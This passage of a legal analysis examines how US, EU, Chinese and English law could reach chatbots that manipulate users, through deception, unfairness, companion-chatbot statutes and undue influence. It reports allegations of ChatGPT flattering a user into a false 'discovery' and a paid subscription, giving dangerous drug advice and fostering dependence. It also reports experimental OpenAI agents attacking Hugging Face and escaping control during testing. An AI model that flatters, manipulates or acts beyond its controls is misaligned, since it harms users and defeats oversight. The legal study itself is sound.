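The medication case falls outside ROSCA and California's privacy rules, and outside the DSA if the assistant talks to the man in private. Article 10(1) of the proposal is more promising because its first part refers to manipulating consumers without mentioning a purchase. The Commission's explanatory memorandum also gives risks to consumers' mental and physical wellbeing as one reason for the proposal. But the second part of Article 10(1) covers interfaces that "otherwise" distort economic behaviour, which implies that the manipulation in the first part must be economic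 too. Dolejš summarises the ban in this narrower way. Since the act concerns commercial practices, a court might well agree, and the ban would then not cover the man's decision to stop taking a drug.

This difficulty is greater in the election case, because a vote has even less to do with economic behaviour. The woman used a private assistant, so Article 25 of the DSA does not apply either. It might apply if she had read the same one-sided summary from an assistant built into a social network. An authority would then have to show that leaving out the other parties' arguments had deceived or manipulated her, or had materially impaired her ability to decide freely.

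## American consumer protection law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It does not depend on an interface or a subscription, as most rules on dark patterns do, or require a decision about a purchase, as European law on unfair commercial practices does. The FTC enforces Section 5, and every state has a broadly similar law that its attorney general can enforce in court.

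Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that old, general legal principles usually deal with new technology better than statutes written for it. Eleven states are now testing general law in suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed between June and November 2026, mostly under their consumer protection laws. No court seems to have ruled on the merits yet.

### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which it still applies, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, a law firm's note, explains. A company deceives consumers if:

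1. it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead them;
2. it would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about the product.

The FTC does not have to show that a company deceived any particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) pointed out in comments to the agency.

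Unfairness does not require a misleading statement. Since 1994, the Act has defined a practice as unfair if:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
3. benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a substantial injury can be lost money, a risk to health or safety, or a small harm to many people. Emotional harm is ordinarily not enough.

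Neither test requires intent. In *Orkin Exterminating v FTC* (1988), a pest-control company had raised annual fees for about 207,000 customers whose contracts did not allow it. The increase cost each customer little but brought Orkin more than $7 million. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unfair, although the agency had not shown that Orkin meant to harm anyone.

State laws vary. In Florida, according to the state's complaint against OpenAI, a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. This is a looser test than the federal one. A company that willfully violates Florida's law, which includes cases where it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, risks a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The FTC, by contrast, usually cannot fine a company for a first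 violation of Section 5 alone.

Texas and Kansas prohibit deceptive practices and have narrower rules on unconscionable conduct, but neither has a general ban on unfair practices. Arizona and Iowa ban unfair practices, but a company that conceals or omits a material fact breaks their laws only if it intends others to rely on the omission. A provider that did not know its chatbot was manipulating people would therefore have a better defence in those two states against a claim that it concealed the problem. California prohibits "fraudulent" business practices, but its courts require only that a practice be likely to deceive the public.

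### What the FTC has done about chatbots

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers (Bloomberg Government, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025). Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, had encouraged the agency to study how companion chatbots affect young people's relationships, mental health and wellbeing. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC does not seem to have published its findings yet.

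The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its AI system's outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect. The company might avoid deceiving them by truthfully disclosing its model's aims. The FTC was mainly concerned with undisclosed ideological objectives, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* points out that the theory also covers other undisclosed objectives.

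Under the proposal, deception law could cover the content of a conversation even if the company has said nothing false about its product. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a note by another law firm, Steptoe, describes the proposal as extending deception to the design and optimisation of models. But the note also describes it as aimed at companies that steer outputs intentionally, which would exclude persuasion that nobody intended.

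The deception test does not contain that limit. Users who reasonably expect a neutral assistant are equally likely to be misled by a slanted one whether the slant came from an instruction or from the training data. Read narrowly, the proposal would apply to a company that deliberately adjusts its model but not to one that never checks it for a slant.

Critics reply that the company may not have made any promise. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, examined what major AI providers tell their customers and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement, because deception ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority under Section 5 and violates the First Amendment.

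The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to enforcement. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken the FTC Act, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a broad probe into the safety of AI systems. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI in October. Neither the investigation nor the demand for information is a charge that a chatbot manipulated its users.

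### Eleven states against OpenAI

The states have gone further than the FTC.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Legal basis | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Consumer protection law, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | False assurances of safety, dangerous advice, flattery and dependence, misuse of children's data |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | Each state's consumer protection law, with extra claims in some states | False assurances of safety, harm to children, manipulation of users |
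| Texas | October | Consumer protection law | Harmful advice, a chatbot that is addictive to children |
| California | November | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | Misleading statements about safeguards, a cyberattack by experimental AI agents |

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four rely on Florida's consumer protection act and allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, as well as the unlawful collection of children's data. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

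Two months later, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Many claims in the eight suits of 14 October resemble those against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The case shows that states can use consumer protection law to change how a product works, but because it was settled, it does not establish that designing a product to be addictive is unlawful.

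The eight states filed in their own courts but share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Some states add claims, such as Montana's under its privacy law and Iowa's over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas then sued OpenAI and Altman in state court, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports.

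California's case concerns how OpenAI described its testing and has little to do with persuasion. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had misled its customers and the public by assuring them that it tested such models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

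California and Florida both add a claim of public nuisance, which protects the health and safety of the community. The claim does not require a purchase, so it could in theory cover a chatbot whose bad advice harmed many people. Courts disagree about how far it extends to products. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim over the promotion of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over the marketing of opioids.

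OpenAI's public replies have focused on children. After Florida sued, the company pointed to its age-prediction tool, its parental controls and a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). In October, it told the Associated Press that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that the product reminds people to take breaks. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

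These replies do not address the allegation that ChatGPT manipulates adults. The average is also weak evidence that few teenagers become dependent, since a small group could spend hours a day on ChatGPT without raising the average much.

### Sycophancy and dependence in the complaints

The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic, affirming what users tell it, and to keep them talking, because long conversations provide training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language seduces users into trusting the program with personal information.

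The complaint's most relevant example concerns Allan Brooks, a man without a high school diploma who discussed mathematics with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him he had made a momentous discovery and urged him to contact government agencies about it. It also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one immediately. When he asked whether this was role-play, it said the discovery was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

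If these allegations are true, a chatbot talked a customer into a purchase by telling him falsehoods about his own work. The allegations do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted this. The complaint calls the design "purposeful" and describes sycophancy as a feature, but OpenAI called the flattery in its April 2025 update a mistake and withdrew the update within days. Florida does not need to prove purpose to win on deception or unfairness, so alleging it gives OpenAI an easier point to dispute.

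Some of the complaint's other evidence is weaker. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That would be alarming if most of the right answers were "no", but many of them may have been "yes". The complaint also cites a Florida Atlantic University study in which 23% of teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. That finding is more relevant to the legal question, but the study covered chatbots in general, not just ChatGPT.

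In the October suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix, the states similarly cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. Iowa accuses the chatbot of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people.

### Safety claims and manipulative output

Most of these suits challenge OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT more than the chatbot's statements to users. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the core allegation of the eight October suits is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, likewise accuses the company of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety.

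It is easier to prove that a company made a misleading safety claim than that its chatbot's persuasion was unlawful, because the claim is public and the company chose the words. Florida, for example, quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". If ChatGPT regularly gave teenagers dangerous advice, a court could find the statement misleading without deciding whether flattery is manipulation or why the model wrote what it did.

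OpenAI still has defences. Courts generally do not treat vague boasts as factual claims, and Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may be such a boast. The statement that safety is core to the company's mission would also be hard to prove false. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes might help OpenAI with claims about accuracy, but it would help less with a specific promise about teenagers.

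The greater drawback is that a state could win its case without making the chatbot any less manipulative, because a company that must stop calling its product safe could delete the claim and change nothing else. A settlement can require more, as Meta's did, but a company that has never promised safety would have less reason to agree to one.

Florida's deception count also targets ChatGPT's own messages. It alleges that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics through first-person pronouns, emotive language and similar features. On this theory, a state can claim deception without pointing to an advertisement, because the conversation itself contains the misleading claim.

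OpenAI would probably reply that reasonable people know they are talking to software. The complaint already argues that young users may not fully understand this, and that others may believe they are talking to a conscious machine. The argument about young users is stronger, because the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on reasonable members of that group.

Even if Florida wins on this point, deception law covers only part of the problem. A chatbot can press people hard without saying anything false, as when it says "Please don't go." Unless the company has left out something material, a state would have to argue that the pressure itself is unfair.

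### Could persuasion itself be unfair?

An unfairness claim must identify an act or practice of the company. If the alleged practice is manipulating customers, the company can say that it never did so. A state would do better to allege that the company released a chatbot without adequately testing how it influences people, or left it running after problems appeared. The unfair practices Florida alleges against OpenAI similarly include inadequate safety testing and features that promote compulsive use.

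In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to challenge a hotel group's weak data security as unfair after hackers stole guests' payment details. Wyndham had not wanted the thefts, but it could still be responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions against them. A company whose chatbot unexpectedly manipulates people is in a similar position, though a court may find it harder to decide what counts as reasonable testing for persuasion.

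The injury must also be substantial. Physical harm could qualify, and so could unwanted subscription payments if enough people make them. Emotional dependence is less likely to qualify, because the FTC does not ordinarily treat emotional harm alone as substantial injury. A state would have a stronger claim if it could show that dependence led people to buy more expensive subscriptions or harmed their health.

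Companies would probably focus on whether users could have avoided the injury, since an adult can close a chat window, ask somebody else or ignore what the chatbot says. But people cannot easily guard against influence they do not notice, and participants in the study by Shi and colleagues often mistook flattery for ordinary chatbot behaviour. Florida argues that users could not avoid the harm because OpenAI did not warn them. That suggests a warning might defeat the claim, although the warning in the shopping experiment described earlier barely reduced the chatbot's influence. A court should therefore consider whether a warning helps people as well as whether the company gave one.

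How the harms compare with the benefits depends on how the state describes the practice. Florida repeatedly claims that the harms outweigh any benefits of using ChatGPT. This is an ambitious claim about a product that many people find useful for work and study, and the state does not need to make it. It could instead compare the harm caused by flattery with the benefits of flattery, or the harm caused by poor testing with the savings from testing less.

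Suppose again that a streaming firm's chatbot keeps 100,000 customers from leaving by pleading with them, which costs them 18 million euros over a year. If a 200,000-euro test would have revealed the pleading, the firm saved about one euro by skipping the test for every 90 euros that customers lost. The chatbot's usefulness for answering other questions would not change that comparison, because the firm could have removed the pleading and kept the chatbot.

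The unfairness standard could therefore cover some unsolicited persuasion, most plausibly when a chatbot repeatedly causes financial or physical harm and the company could have discovered this at modest cost. It is poorly suited to a single odd conversation. OpenAI and other providers would also raise free-speech objections, which could limit any legal theory that treats a chatbot's words as the unlawful practice.

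### The three cases under American consumer law

In the subscription case, the FTC or a state could sue the streaming firm for deception if the chatbot told the customer it would miss her. Section 5 covers false statements on any subject, so this claim is broader than one under the European directive. The statement was arguably material, since it may have helped persuade her to keep paying. The main difficulty is showing that a reasonable adult would believe a support chatbot can miss anyone.

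If the chatbot only pleads, unfairness is the better claim. Her loss of 180 euros over a year is small, but under *Orkin*, small losses to many customers can be substantial. The claim would be strong if customers had to get through the chatbot to cancel and it kept pleading with them, because they could not reasonably avoid the pressure. It would probably fail if the chatbot pleaded once beside a working cancel button.

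The medication case fits American unfairness law better than European consumer law, because the man's injury need not result from a decision to buy something. A hospital stay is a serious physical harm, and a state could argue that the unfair practice was offering a general assistant without testing whether it gives dangerous medical advice over long conversations. The provider would argue that the man could have avoided the harm by asking his doctor, but this argument would be weaker if the assistant had spent weeks undermining his trust in the doctor. The state would also need evidence that the assistant posed this risk to other users, because one man's injury might not show that the provider's practice was unfair.

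The Florida complaint includes a similar example involving Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, and that it had begun to push increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs. However, Nelson had asked about drugs, whereas the man in the medication case had asked only for diet plans.

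A deception claim in the medication case would depend on the provider's advertising. Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT to manage their healthcare. If the man's provider had made similar claims, a state could argue that they misled him about the product. If the provider had advertised the assistant only for recipes and travel plans, the state would have to rely on the assistant's own statements about the drug.

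The election case fails as an unfairness claim because a changed vote is neither a financial loss nor an injury to health. A deception claim is possible if the provider promised neutral summaries, because even an unintended slant could make that promise misleading. The promise would also have to be material, but people who want a news summary may well choose an assistant because they expect it to be impartial.

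If the provider promised nothing, the FTC's proposed policy statement offers a possible argument, because it treats users' reasonable expectations of accuracy and objectivity as relevant. But the statement seems to be aimed at companies that steer their assistants towards a party, which this provider did not do. Even a successful case would establish only that the provider had misled the woman about its product, not that the assistant had wrongly influenced her vote.

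## Laws written for chatbots

When a state sues over a chatbot under general consumer law, the court must decide what words such as "unfair" mean for a conversation. Since late 2025, several American states and China have also adopted rules written for chatbots. Most of these rules concern companion chatbots, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026.

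The laws differ mainly in what counts as a violation. A company violates the Texas law only if it intends certain harms. It can violate the first companion chatbot laws just by leaving out a required precaution, and it may be liable under some of the newest ones if its chatbot flatters a child.

### An intent test in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to physically harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime.

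A Texas court would more naturally ask what the company intended than what the system aimed to do, because the Act prohibits something that a person does, whereas the EU's ban concerns a technique that a system deploys. One could still argue that the system itself can have the necessary aim, since the Act's definition of an AI system, like the EU's, includes systems with implicit objectives.

The Texas bill as introduced went further, stating that an AI system "shall not intentionally use" deceptive trade practices, under a heading about manipulation that circumvents informed decision-making. That provision might have covered a chatbot that misled customers into staying, but the final Act does not contain it.

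The Act covers none of the three hypothetical cases. It would not cover the subscription and election cases even if the companies had planned the persuasion, because keeping a subscription and voting for a party are neither crimes nor among the harmful acts it lists. In the medication case, stopping a prescribed drug is arguably physical self-harm, though the term usually means deliberate injury. The claim would still fail because the provider never intended the assistant to give this advice.

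Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company fixes it, documents the change and adjusts its policies, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, its operator must make clear that it is not. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000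 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the state's definition of a companion narrower than California's, because it covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship. A general assistant that people happen to confide in could therefore fall under California's law but not New York's.

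Neither law requires intent, and an inspector can check fairly easily whether a notice or a protocol exists. But a chatbot that discloses it is an AI can still beg a user to stay. An earlier version of California's bill would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

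### Lists of forbidden techniques

Laws that name manipulative techniques address unsolicited persuasion more directly, but the American ones mainly protect minors. Washington and Oregon enacted theirs in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Users can sue under both laws, but according to LexBlog, only Oregon's allows statutory damages, which do not depend on the size of the loss.

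*Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington Legislature, 2026), the version of Washington's law that the state's House passed, requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". It defines these as techniques that "cause the AI companion chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. One example is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. This closely matches the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, which can occur without anyone having planned them.

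California and New York have since passed laws with longer lists. California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, mostly from July 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits 12 "unsafe AI companion features" from 1 January 2027. Despite the word "companion", the New York law applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including general assistants.

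Small differences in wording can decide whether intent matters. All three states restrict flattery towards minors, for example:

| State | Prohibited behaviour | Does the purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington (House text) | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Probably, because of the word "designed" |
| California | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | No |
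| New York | "flattery or sycophancy" | No |

A developer that accidentally trained a model to flatter people, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-4o, could argue in Washington that nobody designed the praise to create attachment. That argument would not help the developer in California. Evidence of careful testing would help there, because California's law requires only reasonable measures. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue.

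New York's law has no similar allowance for reasonable measures. It covers design features that generate a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction, and sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Because the law identifies these features by what they generate, the argument that behavior a model learned in training is not a design feature looks weak.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

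China's rules protect adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that five government departments issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction.

Article 8 prohibits using "emotional manipulation or other means to induce" users to make unreasonable decisions that damage their rights and interests. The decision does not have to involve a purchase. The article also prohibits catering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

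Article 8 probably covers manipulation that nobody planned, because it does not mention the provider's purpose. Article 10, in the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), forbids providers to make psychological control or addiction a goal of the service. This ban would add little if Article 8 already required such a goal. The words "manipulation" and "induce" could still be read as requiring intent. Even then, a provider that never looked for manipulation could breach Article 10, which also requires providers to monitor their services and promptly correct systematic errors.

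Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and prohibits it from continuing the conversation to delay the exit. This rule would cover a chatbot that hints it has one more thing to say, the most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The hint does not clearly fit the American lists, which focus on guilt, flattery and false intimacy.

The measures exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins doubts that the measures apply to providers outside China. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if someone's health has suffered, though authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

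### The three cases under the other chatbot laws

The subscription case mostly falls outside these laws because the chatbot handles customer service. California and China exclude such chatbots in most circumstances. Under Washington's House text, a support chatbot would not qualify for the exclusion if it both sustains a relationship over several interactions and is likely to provoke emotional responses. A single plea during a cancellation does not meet that description.

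New York exempts a customer-service chatbot only if it cannot respond on other topics. A chatbot built on a general-purpose model might well talk to a lonely customer about her evening, which would put it outside the exemption. The streaming firm would then have to use an approved method to establish that she was an adult before exposing her to any of the twelve features, which include "emotional appeals". If it had not checked her age, it could face a penalty of up to $25,000 over a plea that cost her 180 euros a year. The violation would be the failure to check, and once the firm had established that she was an adult, it could lawfully let the chatbot plead with her.

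In the medication case, the man's age matters even more. If he were 17 and the assistant met California's definition of a companion, Adam's Law would require the provider to take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to treat him or discouraging him from raising health concerns with a professional. If the provider had not taken them, he could sue over his hospital stay. As an adult, he has no such claim, and Senate Bill 243 does not deal with advice about medicine. China's Article 8 fits his case better, since stopping the drug was arguably an unreasonable decision that harmed him. However, the article would apply only if the assistant offered continuing emotional interaction.

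The woman in the election case is old enough to vote, so laws for minors do not protect her directly. New York's law might apply by accident if the provider had not checked her age and the assistant had presented the party's arguments as its personal opinions. The same arguments would probably be lawful in the neutral tone of a news summary.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal statute could override all these state laws, but Congress does not seem to have passed one as of early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot override state law the way an act of Congress can. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or free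 speech. States with onerous rules could also lose federal funding under the order.

States have continued to legislate. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves. The threat to funding may still affect how states enforce their laws. When Texas's governor signed the Texas Legislature's Act in 2025, he told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law ever barred states from enforcing AI rules.

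### Intent tests and design duties compared

The main argument for an intent test is that a company can check its compliance by examining its own plans, and does not risk a penalty for a sentence its chatbot produced that it could not have predicted. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon calls the Texas Act "business friendly" in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* and says the Act's obligations are fewer and much narrower than those in Colorado's AI law.

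An intent test also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. If a company discovers that its chatbot encourages self-harm and keeps it running, a court might infer that the company intended the result, whereas a company that never tested the chatbot leaves no such evidence. Texas tries to correct this by protecting companies that discover a violation through testing or through feedback from others. But a company that did not know about the behaviour hardly needs this protection, because it did not intend it.

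Supporters of design duties argue that children need protection before anyone can establish what a company intended. Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Levy that New York's law was the strongest of its kind in the country. Adam's Law also has some industry support. OpenAI said the law combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

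Critics worry that these duties are too broad. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 because he feared it would in effect keep minors from using the technology at all. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, warned that if companies withdrew their products, poorer students who use AI instead of private tutors would suffer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, an AI tutor that calls an essay "excellent" might be praising it accurately or flattering its author.

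A list can also be too narrow. If a company trains its chatbot to avoid every listed technique, the chatbot might still persuade people in a way the list does not mention, much as the model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment replaced lies with subtler steering. New York's attorney general can add features to the state's list, but only ones that simulate a relationship or deceive minors.

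Adam's Law partly solves this problem by combining its list with a broader duty to assess risks. Before releasing or substantially changing a companion chatbot that children can use, the operator must assess whether the chatbot could foreseeably cause them physical, financial or severe psychological harm. The operator must then take reasonable measures against any such risk it identifies. This suits unsolicited persuasion better than an intent test or a list alone, because the operator has to look for harmful behaviour even if nobody intended it or the list doesn't name it.

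A company that assesses its risks carelessly could still identify few of them and so have few to address. Independent audits are meant to expose careless assessments, but existing products do not need one until 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

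## Undue influence in contracts, gifts and wills

The doctrine of undue influence is much older than the laws discussed so far. It lets a person ask a court to undo her own contract or gift if someone obtained it by abusing her trust or putting too much pressure on her. English judges developed the doctrine, and American courts have their own version. It is separate from the ban on undue influence in the European directive on unfair commercial practices, which authorities use against traders.

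Few people would sue over 15 euros a month, so a larger purchase is a more useful example here. Suppose the lonely customer in the subscription case keeps her subscription and continues talking to the streaming firm's chatbot for months. She tells it about her divorce and her debts, and it tells her that nobody else understands her so well. Eventually it persuades her to pay 6,000 euros for a lifetime plan, which the firm sells but never told the chatbot to promote.

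### Actual and presumed influence

The leading English authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two forms of undue influence. Actual undue influence involves open acts of improper pressure, such as unlawful threats. The other form arises when one person gains influence over another through their relationship and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without any act of persuasion that a witness could describe. Lawyers often call this presumed undue influence, because the person who complains can usually rely on a presumption:

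1. She shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not readily account for it.
3. The other party must then produce evidence that she decided freely. Otherwise, the court can infer undue influence.

In a few relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts assume that one party had influence over the other, so the claimant need not prove it. To rely on the presumption of undue influence, she must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Without that requirement, as Lord Nicholls observed, the law would treat every child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect.

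The second step comes from *Allcard v. Skinner*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1887. Miss Allcard had joined a religious sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given away almost all her property. After leaving, she tried to recover part of it. Lord Justice Lindley found that nobody had put unfair pressure on her, beyond what inevitably came from her training, her vows and the sisterhood's rules. He still thought she could have taken back her gifts if she had acted sooner, but she had waited about six years.

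This is probably the old case closest to unsolicited persuasion, because the pressure came from a way of life and not from anything a particular person did to her. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote the sisterhood's rules and knew what they required.

### Influence without wrongdoing

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the Court of Appeal rejected the defence that the recipient of a gift had done nothing wrong. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, had given £297,005 to a neighbour who cared for him. This was nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing in his investments exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000. The trial judge had let the gift stand after finding that it was entirely his own idea. A company that never wanted its chatbot to persuade anyone will raise a similar defence.

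The Court of Appeal set the gift aside. Pritler had received no advice, and nobody had told him how much he was giving away or what it would cost him in tax. The neighbour argued that she had behaved unimpeachably. The judges doubted this because she had lied about the money after Pritler died, but they held that good behaviour would not be a defence anyway. Courts set aside such gifts as a matter of public policy, to protect relationships of trust from abuse, and need not find that the recipient did anything wrong.

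The same court confirmed this two years later in *Pesticcio v Huet*. According to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a man with mental and physical disabilities had given his sister a house he inherited from their mother. Her lawyer insisted she had done nothing wrong. Lord Justice Mummery replied that a court may undo a transaction even if nobody could criticise the conduct of the person who benefited.

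Not everyone accepts that a court should intervene when nobody has done wrong. In *Undue Influence*, a post to a mailing list for lawyers, Neyers (2004) asked what would justify this, and why anyone should have to look out for another person's interests. If the reason is public policy, he asked which policy, and why it outweighs certainty. The case law is not uniform either. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused their influence. In *Hewett v First Plus Financial Group Plc*, a 2010 case about a husband who hid an affair from his wife while she agreed to a loan on their home, the Court of Appeal also called the abuse of confidence an equitable wrong.

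This disagreement matters more for the lifetime plan than for a gift. *Allcard*, *Hammond* and *Pesticcio* all concerned gifts, and making an innocent person return a gift is less harsh than undoing a sale by a business that supplied something in exchange. Because the streaming firm sold the customer a real product at its usual price, it would have a better argument than Pritler's neighbour that a court should find some impropriety before it intervenes.

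### The lifetime plan

The customer would first have to prove that she trusted the chatbot, because a customer's relationship with a support chatbot is not one in which courts presume influence. Her evidence could be unusually good. English judges have remarked that undue influence tends to happen without witnesses, so people often have to prove it from circumstances, but the firm's servers may hold every word of her conversations. If she consulted the chatbot before every decision and told it things she told nobody else, the transcript would show her dependence quite clearly.

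The firm could reply that she trusted the chatbot with her feelings, not her money. Lord Nicholls did refer to trust in managing a person's financial affairs when he described what normally raises the presumption. But he also said no single test covers every case, and he included reliance, dependence and vulnerability among what courts look for. The firm's objection would be weak if she had asked the chatbot how to deal with her debts.

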